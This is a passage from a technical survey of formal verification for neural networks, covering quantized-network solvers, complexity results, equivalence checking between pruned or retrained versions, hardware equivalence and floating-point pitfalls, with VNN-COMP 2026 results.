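Precision also affected fairness. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' maths scores, from 0 to 100. They then found the largest possible difference in predicted scores between two students who differ only in gender, by raising the allowed difference until the solver returned UNSAT. The largest difference was 22 points at 6 bits, 17 at 7, 16 at 8, and 15 at both 9 and 10. The average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6, so an accuracy test would have missed the change.

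### Removing cases before the search

In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić reduce the solver's work by simplifying the formula beforehand. They first pass ranges of values through the network to get a lower and an upper limit for each neuron's sum. These limits may be too wide but never too narrow, so using them to simplify the formula cannot cause a false proof.

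If a sum can never be negative, or can never reach the upper limit, the formula can omit the corresponding case of the clamp as a **dead branch**. In the example neuron, t lies between 8 and 183, so the formula can omit both cases and use y = t.

The general rule would reserve 18 bits for the example's sum, including one for the sign, but the sum's maximum is 2,805, so 13 bits are enough.

Neurons that read the same input can share multiplications. If one neuron needs 3x and another needs 6x, the formula can compute 3x once and shift it to get 6x. Two 8-bit weights have about a 0.4 percent chance of being equal if all values are equally likely. An input that feeds 64 neurons has 2,016 pairs of weights, so about eight pairs would be equal on average. The fortiss group's factoring shares additions instead, which works less well here because two neurons rarely have equal weights for more than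 one input.

The test network had the same layout as the 890-neuron network above, but it used 6 bits per number and was trained to account for rounding. The table gives the share of robustness queries solved on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes. "Old" means the balanced encoding of 2020, tested with two different SAT solvers as Boolector's backend.

| Change allowed per pixel | MNIST: old, Lingeling | MNIST: old, CaDiCaL | MNIST: new, CaDiCaL | Clothes: old, CaDiCaL | Clothes: new, CaDiCaL |
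|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grey level | 64% | 93% | 100% | 51% | 87% |
| 2 | 0% | 20% | 95% | 8% | 81% |
| 3 | 0% | 2% | 74% | 2% | 63% |
| 4 | 0% | 1% | 56% | 0% | 41% |

The median time for a solved MNIST query fell from 8,803 seconds with the old encoding and Lingeling to 5 seconds with the new encoding and CaDiCaL. The paper's claim of a more than thousandfold speed-up is based on these figures, but part of the gain came from the better SAT solver. The old encoding took 2,798 seconds with CaDiCaL, so the new encoding alone was about 560 times faster. This comparison still favours the old encoding, because its median leaves out the many harder queries it never solved.

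Removing dead branches produced nearly all of the gain. With every technique switched on, the solver finished 318 of 391 MNIST queries. It finished 88 without dead-branch removal, 315 without narrower sums, and 316 without shared multiplications. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that the last two techniques make Boolector's local search less effective. These techniques may also add little because they duplicate work. In a bit-blasted circuit, 3x and 6x can use the same adder gates with shifted wires, so any tool that merges duplicate gates, as ABC's structural hashing does, would find this sharing without them.

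### The complexity result and its correction

The same paper proves that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. The proof depends on allowing the property to use logical operations on whole bit-vectors and on writing the width of the numbers in decimal, so that seven digits are enough to specify numbers with a million bits. Many readers took the result to mean that quantization makes verification fundamentally harder.

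The proof uses such huge numbers to encode formulas such as "for all a there exists b such that …". With k variables under "for all", there are 2^k combinations of their values, and the constructed network uses numbers with 2^k bits, one for each combination. A single input can then hold the answers for all combinations, and one logical operation on the bit-vectors evaluates part of the formula for all of them at once. With 20 such variables, each neuron would hold more than a million bits, which no deployed network's neurons do.

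Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, separate the cases:

| Problem | Property given by linear inequalities | Property given by bit-vector logic |
|---|---|---|
| Network already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Real-valued weights, with the fixed-point precision stated separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

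In the upper row, the weights use as many bits as the precision allows, so an input cannot be far longer than the network's description. Running the network therefore checks a proposed counterexample quickly, and the problem stays in NP.

Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the network, because the bit-vector logic alone is in NP. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the richer properties, but their table shows that it requires both a rich property and a precision stated separately. An 8-bit network ready to run on a chip belongs in the table's upper row, in the same complexity class as a BNN. It is still harder to verify in practice than a BNN of the same layout, and circuit size is a more plausible explanation than PSPACE complexity.

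### Keeping the integers whole

Integer programming avoids bit-blasting. A neuron's value stays a single integer variable, whatever its width. In the example neuron, the result r of dividing the sum s by 16 and rounding down takes two inequalities:

16r ≤ s ≤ 16r + 15

For s = 785, only r = 49 satisfies both inequalities, since 784 ≤ 785 ≤ 799. Clamping needs a few extra binary variables to encode which case applies. Limits on the sum can remove these variables, just as they can remove dead branches.

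Zhang and colleagues built QVIP on this idea, using the commercial solver Gurobi. Their encoding is exact and has at most four times as many constraints as neurons. They tested networks with 858 to 894 neurons and 4 to 10 bits per weight, and report that QVIP was about a hundred times faster than Henzinger and colleagues' encoding and solved more queries. It could handle changes of up to 30 grey levels per pixel, compared with 4 in the earlier experiments.

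They also found that more bits made their networks much more robust at similar accuracy. This is consistent with the zigzag in the tiny example, because they trained a separate network at each precision, with rounding applied during training, whereas Giacobbe and colleagues rounded one trained network to several precisions.

### Bounds on the quantization error

Another approach is to prove that the quantized network's outputs stay close to the original's. If every class score changes by at most e, and the original network's winning class always leads by more than 2e, both networks choose the same class. A proof for the original network then also covers the quantized one.

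*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) computes bounds on quantization error with zonotopes, which record how values depend on each other. Each value is a centre plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1. If a = 10 + u and b = 9 + u, their difference is exactly 1 because they share u. If we knew only that a is between 9 and 11 and b is between 8 and 10, the difference could be anything from −1 to 3. Rounding to the nearest integer adds a new unknown with weight ½. Debbas and colleagues treat rounding and clamping as one operation with one new unknown, analyse the original and quantized networks separately, and subtract the results. A tighter version adds conditions, such as that a clamped value cannot be negative, and solves a linear program at the end.

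The experiments used ten of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, at 6, 8 and 10 bits. They compared the results with those of the symbolic mode of QEBVerif, a tool from 2023. The table shows the average width of the error bounds, where smaller is better. The inputs could vary around one test point by the given number of steps of 1/256.

| Input change | Plain zonotopes | With extra conditions | QEBVerif, symbolic mode |
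|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Plain zonotopes took a few milliseconds and the other two methods usually less than a second. The new method is better for small input changes and QEBVerif for large ones. However, the comparison leaves out QEBVerif's optional integer programming stage, which is slower but makes its bounds more precise.

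At 19 steps, the zonotope bounds varied by less than 0.3 percent between 6 and 10 bits. The actual rounding error should shrink considerably over that range, so the bounds are wide mostly because the approximation is loose, and they provide little evidence about whether 6 bits are enough.

An error measured in tests gives a weaker guarantee still. *Certified but Private* (2026) presents PANDA, a system that lets an outsider check a robustness certificate through a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only that the check succeeded. PANDA runs both the network and the robustness calculation in integers. In tests, its output bounds differed from those of the real-number method by less than 10 percent, and it certified every case that method did. But according to the paper, the rounded calculation has not been shown to be sound for the quantized network, so the proof guarantees that the integer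 constraints hold but not yet that the network is robust.

All these methods assume that the stored weights are correct. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) deals with attackers who change bits in the weights.

### Sizes and bit widths

| Work | Neurons | Bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giacobbe and colleagues, dense network | 890 | 6 to 10 | Exact verdicts, up to 2 grey levels |
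| Giacobbe and colleagues, convolutional network | 2,238 | 6 | Exact verdicts; every query timed out from 7 bits up |
| Henzinger and colleagues | 890 | 6 | Exact verdicts, up to 4 grey levels |
| Zhang and colleagues | 858 to 894 | 4 to 10 | Exact verdicts, up to 30 grey levels |
| Debbas and colleagues | 300 hidden | 6, 8 and 10 | Bounds on the quantization error |

The exact methods in the table handle networks of up to about 900 neurons at 10 bits and about 2,200 at 6 bits. One of the BNNs that Jia and Rinard verified had about 48,000 neurons, though they had trained it to be easy to check. Debbas and colleagues still describe exact methods for quantized networks as computationally demanding and hard to scale.

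Extra bits slow the search far more than the growth in formula size suggests. Giacobbe and colleagues proved the convolutional network robust on 99 percent of the tested images at 6 bits, with a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes, but got no verdicts at 7 bits. On their dense network, going from 6 to 10 bits made queries 30 times slower, although the number of gates should grow no more than about threefold, because it is roughly proportional to the number of weight bits times the number of input bits.

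Using fewer bits makes an exact proof more likely to finish, but it may reduce the network's accuracy and robustness. In the 2020 experiment, 7 bits were enough for more than 90 percent accuracy, but more than 90 percent robustness required 9 bits. A query at 9 bits took almost four times as long as one at 7 bits.

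## Checking that two networks behave the same

Besides quantizing trained networks, engineers prune them (delete weights or neurons to save time and energy), retrain them on new data and build them into chips. Each change produces a new version, and someone has to show that it still behaves like the old one. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) notes that most compression methods rely on tests and offer no proof of this. *NeuroDiff* (2020) argues that safety-critical systems need a guarantee, because a single wrong answer can lead to disaster.

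Equivalence is easier to specify than most properties because the old network serves as the specification. For a network that recognizes road signs, for example, nobody has to define a stop sign. ABC's developers also originally built its checker to check equivalence.

### What counts as the same

Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, define several criteria. For two networks f and f′ with the same inputs and classes, the main ones are:

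- **Exact equivalence:** f(x) = f′(x) for every input x, so all scores are equal.
- **ε-equivalence:** ‖f(x) − f′(x)‖ₚ < ε for every input x. With p = ∞, every single score must change by less than ε.
- **Top-class equivalence:** for every input, the same class has the highest score in both networks.

Two networks can choose the same class but give different scores, or give similar scores but choose different classes. The first row below is an example of the first case from Eleftheriadis and colleagues, and the second row shows the other case.

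| Scores of f | Scores of f′ | Largest change | Top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.60, 0.15 | 0.10 | second in both |
| 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 0.35, 0.34, 0.31 | 0.01 | second, then first |

Small errors can also add up over several changes. Suppose an output is 0.50 in the original network, 0.57 after pruning and 0.64 after quantization. Each step stays within ε = 0.1, but the total change is 0.14. Top-class equivalence, however, holds for the whole chain if it holds for each step.

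The choice of criterion also determines which earlier proofs still apply to the new network. Exact equivalence preserves every input-output property. Top-class equivalence preserves local robustness, which depends only on the class, but not fairness with a confidence threshold, which depends on the scores. ε-equivalence preserves a limit on a score if the old network meets it with a margin of ε. For example, if the aircraft network's score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500, the old network's score must stay below 1,500 − ε.

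### Both networks in one formula

For BNNs, Narodytska and colleagues write the check as a single SAT formula:

x is a legal input AND BNN₁(x, o₁) AND BNN₂(x, o₂) AND o₁ ≠ o₂

Here o₁ and o₂ are the predicted classes, so the criterion is top-class equivalence. Both networks receive the same input x, whereas the two copies of a network in the fairness formula for logic gate networks receive different inputs.

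Narodytska and colleagues suggest two uses for this check. One is to check a network after compression or possible tampering. The other is to check whether the order of two preprocessing steps matters, such as blurring and rotating an image. The two networks are then the same BNN with the steps in a different order. Their experiments cover only robustness, so they don't show how large a pair of BNNs the formula can handle. Deciding whether some input makes a two-class BNN output +1 is NP-complete. Such an input exists exactly when the BNN differs from one that always outputs −1, so deciding whether two BNNs differ is at least as hard in the worst case.

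Eleftheriadis and colleagues study ordinary networks with real-valued weights. They use the SMT solver Z3, which can reason about real numbers as well as bits. Each neuron has one variable z for its weighted sum and another, h, for its output:

z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

(z ≥ 0 AND h = z) OR (z < 0 AND h = 0)

The second line describes ReLU. The formula contains these constraints for both networks, plus the negation of the chosen criterion. For top-class equivalence with two classes, the negation is

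(y₁ ≥ y₂ AND y′₂ > y′₁) OR (y₂ > y₁ AND y′₁ ≥ y′₂),

where y and y′ are the scores of the two networks.

They ran Z3 on a laptop, with a ten-minute limit when the two networks were not identical. One group of networks had learned to recognize three or more consecutive ones in a ten-bit string. The others classified MNIST digits or steered a car within its lane. The table gives some of the results. The middle criterion is that no score changes by 10 or more. They chose this generous limit because nothing in these networks keeps the scores within a fixed range.

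| Networks compared | Parameters | Exact equivalence | Scores within 10 | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, identical copies | 7,960 | proved, 2.5 s | proved, 2.6 s | proved, 2.7 s |
| Digits, identical copies | 5.6 million | proved, 24 min | proved, 26 min | proved, 26 min |
| Digits, one weight changed | 7,960 | not reported | proved, 30 s | timeout |
| Digits, two weights changed | 7,960 | not reported | timeout | timeout |
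| Ten bits, different layouts | 457 and 437 | different, 0.1 s | proved, 531 s | proved, 182 s |
| Ten bits, different layouts | 3,902 and 4,442 | different, 1.1 s | timeout | timeout |
| Digits, different layouts | 159,010 and 199,210 | different, 45 s | different, 120 s | different, 118 s |

The time to prove that identical copies behave the same grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, probably because Z3 detects that both halves of the formula are the same and has little to search. Changing two of 7,960 weights makes it time out. Counterexamples are much easier to find than proofs, even for networks with hundreds of thousands of parameters.

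The two networks in the smaller ten-bit pair give different scores but always choose the same class. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible inputs, and running both networks on all of them would take far less than 182 seconds. With the paper's encoding, which allows real-valued inputs between a lower and an upper bound, the proof would also cover fractions.

The steering networks show how weak the practical guarantees were. Eleftheriadis and colleagues compared versions of one network after 30, 35 and 40 passes through the training data. Z3 found within two seconds that the outputs were not identical, but in ten minutes it could not determine whether they ever differ by 0.5 or more, about 29 degrees of steering angle.

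### When SAT sweeping helps

Eleftheriadis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from equivalence checking for digital circuits, possibly by comparing the networks layer by layer. SAT sweeping already works through circuits in a similar way, but it helps only if the two networks share many signals.

Suppose someone changes one weight in a BNN with three hidden layers of 100 neurons each. If the weight belongs to a neuron in the last hidden layer, the other 299 neurons still compute the same functions. A sweep can merge each of them with its counterpart, even if the new version lists the neurons in a different order. This leaves only the changed neuron and the class scores to compare.

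If the changed neuron is in the first layer, the sweep can merge the other 99 neurons there. But in a fully connected network, the changed neuron affects all 200 neurons in the later layers. Some of these may still match their counterparts, because one input in 100 matters only when the count is at the threshold. Simulation on a few thousand inputs would probably rule out most pairs, and the SAT solver would then have to compare two different circuits from the second layer onwards.

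Retraining usually changes neurons in every layer. For example, a neuron might fire when at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are true. If retraining reverses the sign of its third weight, the new neuron fires when at least two of x₁, x₂ and NOT x₃ are true. The two neurons disagree whenever x₁ and x₂ differ, which is on half of all inputs. The networks may still give the same class for every input because other neurons compensate, but a sweep finds nothing to merge and only adds to the running time.

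Sweeping is much more promising when the change is supposed to preserve every neuron's output exactly, as with the fortiss factoring, which rearranges the counting inside a layer. A sweep could compare the original and factored circuits one neuron at a time. This may still be slow for wide layers, because each comparison involves two adders that sum hundreds of bits in different orders.

In the 7,960-parameter network above, which has one hidden layer of ten neurons, changing two weights can affect at most two hidden neurons. A layer-by-layer method could therefore merge at least eight hidden neurons with their counterparts in the original network. ABC cannot do this because the network computes with real numbers, but an SMT solver could use the same idea.

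### Tracking the difference

After retraining, two corresponding neurons rarely compute the same function, but their values may still be close. Differential verification uses this closeness by bounding the difference between the networks at every layer. NeuroDiff does so for two networks that differ only in their weights.

If a neuron has the value v₁ in the first network and v₂ in the second, their difference is Δ = v₁ − v₂. After the next layer applies weights w₁ and w₂ and biases b₁ and b₂, the new difference is

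w₁Δ + (w₁ − w₂)v₂ + (b₁ − b₂).

When the weights are similar, the middle term stays small. For example, let the first layer compute 5x + 1 in one network and 4.9x + 1 in the other, for x between 0 and 10. The second layer multiplies by 2 and 2.1. Calculating a separate range for each network and subtracting gives much wider bounds than tracking the difference:

| | First network | Second network | Difference from separate ranges | Difference tracked directly | True difference |
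|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 1 to 51 | 1 to 50 | −49 to 50 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| After layer 2 | 2 to 102 | 2.1 to 105 | −103 to 99.9 | −5 to 1.9 | −3 to −0.1 |

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, replace such ranges with zonotopes, which Debbas and colleagues used for quantization errors. Their tool, VeryDiff, computes one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference. The difficult step is ReLU, where the neuron in each network may be always positive, always negative or undecided, which makes nine combinations. VeryDiff needs no extra approximation of the difference in six of them and covers the other three with a slightly larger region. If the final bounds are too wide for a proof, it halves the input region and tries again on each part.

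### Same class when the network is confident

Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding whether two ReLU networks ever disagree on the top class is NP-complete, so proving that they never do is coNP-complete. ε-equivalence has the same complexity.

In practice, tracking the difference helps prove ε-equivalence but not top-class equivalence. On two sets of MNIST queries, VeryDiff proved slightly fewer cases of top-class equivalence with the third zonotope than without it (1,401 instead of 1,433 on one set, and 885 instead of 895 on the other). This is because the old network may give two classes almost equal scores. Even a tiny change can then reverse their order, so a bound on the change doesn't prove that the top class stays the same. This may also be why Z3 could bound the effect of one changed weight on the scores but not on the class.

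Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the old network is confident. They call the new network δ-top-1 equivalent to the old one if it chooses the same class for every input on which the old network's confidence is at least δ. The confidence is the winning class's softmax value, exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes, where z stands for the scores. If it is at least δ, the winning score leads every other score by at least

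ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.9, the required lead is ln 9, or about 2.2. If no score changes by as much as 1.1, the class cannot change. VeryDiff checks all outputs with this lead, which may include some whose confidence is below 90 percent. With two classes, the lead is equivalent to 90 percent confidence, but with five, a lead of 2.2 over each of the others is possible at a confidence of only 9/13, or 69 percent. Proofs remain valid because they cover more inputs than necessary, but some attempts may fail on inputs below the threshold.

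Their main test came from CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where a network may have to classify particle jets under strict time limits. Teuber and colleagues trained four networks with 40 to 160 hidden neurons, pruned between 10 and 50 percent of the neurons and trained the results further. They compared VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, the general verifier that Benamira and colleagues also used for comparison:

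| Task | Criterion | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Scores within 0.05 | 150 | 121 | 15 |
| MNIST, pruned | Scores within 1 | 352 | 175 | 517 |
| Particle jets | Same class when confident | 77 | 18 | 325 |

The speed-ups cover only queries that both tools solved. Teuber and colleagues acknowledge that the MNIST figure may be exaggerated because α,β-CROWN was set to spend 80 percent of its time refining bounds. All tools also ran on a single processor thread. α,β-CROWN was better at finding differences, with 110 counterexamples on MNIST compared with 62.

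Of the 1,600 particle-jet queries, 77 ended in proofs and 1,427 in counterexamples. In 17 of the 40 pruned networks, accuracy fell from about 75 percent to below 57 percent, which an ordinary test would reveal. Each network had 40 queries, so these 17 account for at most 680 of the counterexamples. At least 747 came from networks whose accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the original. Similar accuracy is therefore poor evidence that two networks give the same answers, although some of the disagreements may involve inputs that no detector would record.

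A proof at a high threshold may also cover very few inputs. The thresholds ranged from 0.5 to 0.9999999, and only the lower ones give a broad guarantee. In one of the better results, VeryDiff took five minutes to prove equivalence at δ = 0.9 for a network after 10 percent pruning and one more pass through the training data. Without the difference zonotope, it had covered only 19 percent of the input region after ten minutes.

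Tracking the difference between two networks speeds up proofs less as the networks become less alike. On small networks that classify grains of rice, it often made proofs more than 100 times faster when the weights had changed little. The speedup was smaller with heavier pruning, longer retraining, or four hidden layers instead of two. When a check fails, *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation* (2024) proposes using the measured discrepancy to retrain the compressed network. The repaired network then needs a new check.

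### From the trained model to the chip

Hardware equivalence checking is already routine in industry. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) reports that engineers use it to compare two hardware descriptions, to compare a description with the gates synthesized from it, and to check late changes to a design. *EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists ABC among the open-source tools for such comparisons, and Synopsys Formality and Cadence Conformal among the commercial ones. Other commercial tools compare hardware with a C or C++ program. None of these tools can directly read a model in PyTorch, the framework used to train many networks, so engineers often compare the model with the hardware by simulation.

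*Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes an AI agent for research, includes a circuit that multiplies and adds small integers, the basic operation of a neural network. The circuit's hardware description matched a Python model bit for bit on random inputs and on extreme ones, such as blocks containing only −128 or only 127. The final gates also matched on a fixed workload. These checks tested only a sample of cases, although the document calls them "equivalence". The test program always loads the weights in exactly eight clock cycles per block, so the results hold only for that timing. A formal check would have to state this condition as an assumption.

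EquivFusion translates PyTorch, C++ and several hardware formats into one common form, builds a miter and passes it to Z3, Bitwuzla or Kissat. It can also write the miter as an and-inverter graph, though ABC is not one of its solvers. In one case study, Zhu and colleagues checked a PyTorch dot product of two-element vectors of 8-bit integers against a netlist from Yosys. The solver proved them equivalent with an 8-bit output but found a difference with a 32-bit output.

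They trace the difference to sign extension, which fills the new upper bits of a widened number with copies of its sign bit. For instance, the bits 11001000 become −56 with sign extension and 200 if the new bits are zeros. The lowest eight bits are the same either way, so the difference doesn't show in an 8-bit output. Such bugs matter for quantized networks, whose sums are much wider than their inputs.

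A dot product of two pairs of numbers is a very small part of an accelerator. A complete layer would have hundreds of such products for each neuron, and Zhu and colleagues give no running times for estimating how long a layer would take to check. They did prove that two quite different sorting methods give the same result for eight 8-bit numbers. The two sorting circuits probably have few matching signals, which suggests that a small comparison can succeed without many.

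Networks made of small lookup tables should be easier to check. A table with six inputs has only 64 rows. If the chip keeps the output of each table as a separate signal, a sweep can match the two versions table by table.

A successful check shows that the hardware computes the same function as the model, including the model's errors. If the model mistakes some stop signs for priority signs, the chip will too. A failed check does not show which side is wrong. In the dot product, the hardware may have computed the intended result, since sign extension is the normal way to widen signed numbers, and the PyTorch version may have needed correcting.

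The proof also depends on the reference model. Designers usually compare an 8-bit chip with an 8-bit model, because the chip cannot exactly match the original floating-point network. Such a proof shows only that the gates match the quantized model, so the quantized model must be compared with the original network separately, using one of the looser criteria.

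## Floating-point networks, larger models and the limits of a proof

Most trained networks store their weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, and many also compute with them. Each number has a sign, an 8-bit exponent and a significand of 24 binary digits. A chip that runs such a network still consists of gates, so a miter and a SAT solver could check it in principle, but the circuit would be enormous. To add two floating-point numbers, the circuit has to shift the smaller one until the exponents match, add, shift the result back and round. The two shifts alone take about 800 gates, because the shift distance depends on the numbers. By a rough count, multiplying an input by a fixed weight and adding the product to a sum takes nearly 3,000 gates, compared with about 200 for an 8-bit weight and five for a binarized one. A floating-point neuron with 784 inputs would therefore need over 2 million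 gates.

Most verifiers therefore treat every number as a real number instead of building a circuit. The weighted sums are then linear and easy to handle, so only the activation functions need special treatment.

### Bounding a ReLU

Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 3, a neuron computes h = max(0, x), and the network outputs y = h − x/2. The property to prove is that y is never negative, which is true because y = |x|/2. But a verifier that tracks the ranges of h (0 to 3) and x/2 (−0.5 to 1.5) separately can prove only that y ≥ −1.5.

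Linear bounds keep the connection between h and x. If x lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, then for any a from 0 to 1

a·x ≤ h ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

Here the upper bound is h ≤ 0.75x + 0.75, so y is at most 0.25x + 0.75, which never exceeds 1.5. The lower bound depends on the choice of a:

| Lower bound on h | Resulting bound on y | Its smallest value |
|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | y ≥ −x/2 | −1.5 |
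| h ≥ x | y ≥ x/2 | −0.5 |
| h ≥ x/2 | y ≥ 0 | 0 |

The choice a = ½ proves the property. In a large network, even the best choice may give a bound that is too loose, and the verifier then splits the problem into cases. In this example, if x ≥ 0, the neuron passes x through and y = x/2. If x ≤ 0, the neuron outputs 0 and y = −x/2. In both cases, y is at least 0. With n undecided neurons there can be 2^n combinations of cases, so verifiers split as few neurons as possible.

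Integer programming leaves the choice of case to a variable d, which must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ x,  h ≤ 3d,  h ≤ x + 1 − d

With d = 1 these inequalities force h = x, and with d = 0 they force h = 0. If d can be a fraction, the largest possible h is 0.75x + 0.75, the same upper bound as before.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these methods. It adjusts the slopes a by gradient ascent (the α in its name), builds the case splits into its bounds (the β) and runs on graphics processors. For smaller networks it can also use integer programming. People often shorten the name to "abcrown", but the program is unrelated to ABC and works with linear bounds instead of gates.

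### The 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN won the latest competition for neural network verifiers, held in Lisbon in July 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that 11 teams entered 13 tools. In 2025 there had been eight teams, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150. These are the five best tools on the 3,373 problems of the regular track, in order of final score:

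| Tool | Counterexamples | Proofs | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 963 | 1,028 | 0 |

The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs with 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, although some of them allowed only one pixel to change. A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. On another benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 robustness problems, which included 18 it had failed to solve in an earlier run that allowed 1,000 seconds per problem.

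The best real-valued network in that benchmark is provably robust on 66 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, and another is provably robust on 35 percent for changes of up to 8/255. The BNNs and truth-table networks described earlier reached at most 32 and 23 percent. However, proofs take longer for real-valued networks. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5 percent of 60,000 queries, and on 14 percent for one of the networks.

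One benchmark uses binarized networks trained on the same German traffic signs as the fortiss networks. Its three networks have 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, nearly all of them binary, and recognise 82 to 96 percent of the test signs. Each of the 45 problems is to determine whether an image keeps its label when every pixel value may change by up to a set limit, which ranges from 1 to 15 across the problems. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. No tool proved any image robust. At most nine of the properties can be true, so there was little to prove. Linear bounds also fit the sign function badly because it jumps from −1 to +1. None of the SAT solvers built for binarized networks took part, so the result doesn't show how they would have done.

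### Wrong answers

The 13 tools received 1,135 penalties in total. Agate, an early version of a new tool, received 955 of them, and its developer reports a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. The published totals do not separate such errors from false proofs, which are far more serious, so NeuralSAT's 94 penalties could be either.

False proofs are also hard to catch. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they count a proof as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems with small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT received full points for these proofs, but it had ten penalties elsewhere. It is unclear whether all 200 proofs are right, because the benchmark's proposers had removed most images with known counterexamples and warn that the benchmark may miss soundness errors as a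 result.

Two other benchmarks test for such errors directly. One contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on this benchmark, and NeuralSAT received eight of its penalties there. The other consists of ReLU networks built from random 3SAT formulas with known answers, much as Cheng and colleagues built BNNs from 3SAT formulas. Four tools solved all 100 of its problems, while SuperSimple, an intentionally basic tool, received 14 penalties.

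Vibecheck came second without a penalty, even though a language model wrote its code. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic. The lack of penalties is good evidence that Vibecheck makes few gross errors, but weaker evidence that its proofs are correct where no other tool could check them.

### Certificates for real-number proofs

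A certificate would remove the need to trust any of these tools. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates to the verifier Marabou, which solves linear constraints and splits ReLUs into cases. Their toy network has an input x₁ between 2 and 3, an input x₂ between −1 and 1, and two neurons in a row:

b₁ = x₁ − x₂,  f₁ = max(0, b₁),  b₂ = −2f₁,  f₂ = max(0, b₂)

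The query asks whether the output f₂ can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof that it cannot is a tree of cases, and every branch ends in a contradiction:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Off, so b₁ ≤ 0 | Either | b₁ is at least 2 − 1 = 1 |
| On, so f₁ = b₁ | Off, so f₂ = 0 | f₂ must be at least 0.25 |
| On, so f₁ = b₁ | On, so b₂ ≥ 0 | b₂ = −2x₁ + 2x₂ is at most −4 + 2 = −2 |

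For the bottom row, the certificate lists a multiplier for each of the network's equations. When the checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results, b₁ and f₁ cancel, which leaves b₂ = −2x₁ + 2x₂. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other. The checker only has to do arithmetic and compare bounds.

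On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, recording the certificates added 5.7 percent to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than finding the proof. But these networks have only 300 neurons each. The method covers piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU, but not smooth ones such as the sigmoid.

Researchers have continued this work, but the 2026 competition still did not require certificates for proofs. Ladner and colleagues call such certificates a longer-term goal. Certified proofs already exist for BNNs.

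### Real numbers and rounded ones

Even a perfect certificate of this kind concerns a network that computes with real numbers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show how the deployed version can differ. SoftSign, a cheap substitute for the sigmoid, computes x/(1 + |x|). In real arithmetic, a larger input always gives a larger output. In 32-bit arithmetic, it can give a smaller one:

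| | x = 15 | x ≈ 15.00000286 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + x, exact | 16 | 16.00000286 |
| 1 + x, rounded | 16 | 16.00000381 |
| x/(1 + x), rounded | 0.9375 | 0.93749994 |

Just above 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000019 apart. The sum has to round up, and the quotient comes out too small.

Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 is 0, because 2^24 + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format has. But (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 is 1. The ONNX file format doesn't prescribe an order, so the same file can give different outputs on different machines.

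Two studies used such errors to make verified networks fail. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard, the developers of MiniSatCS, searched near the edge of what a complete verifier accepts as robust and found inputs there that the running network misclassified. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues built a network with a hidden trigger that a verifier missed because of rounding in the verifier's own calculations.

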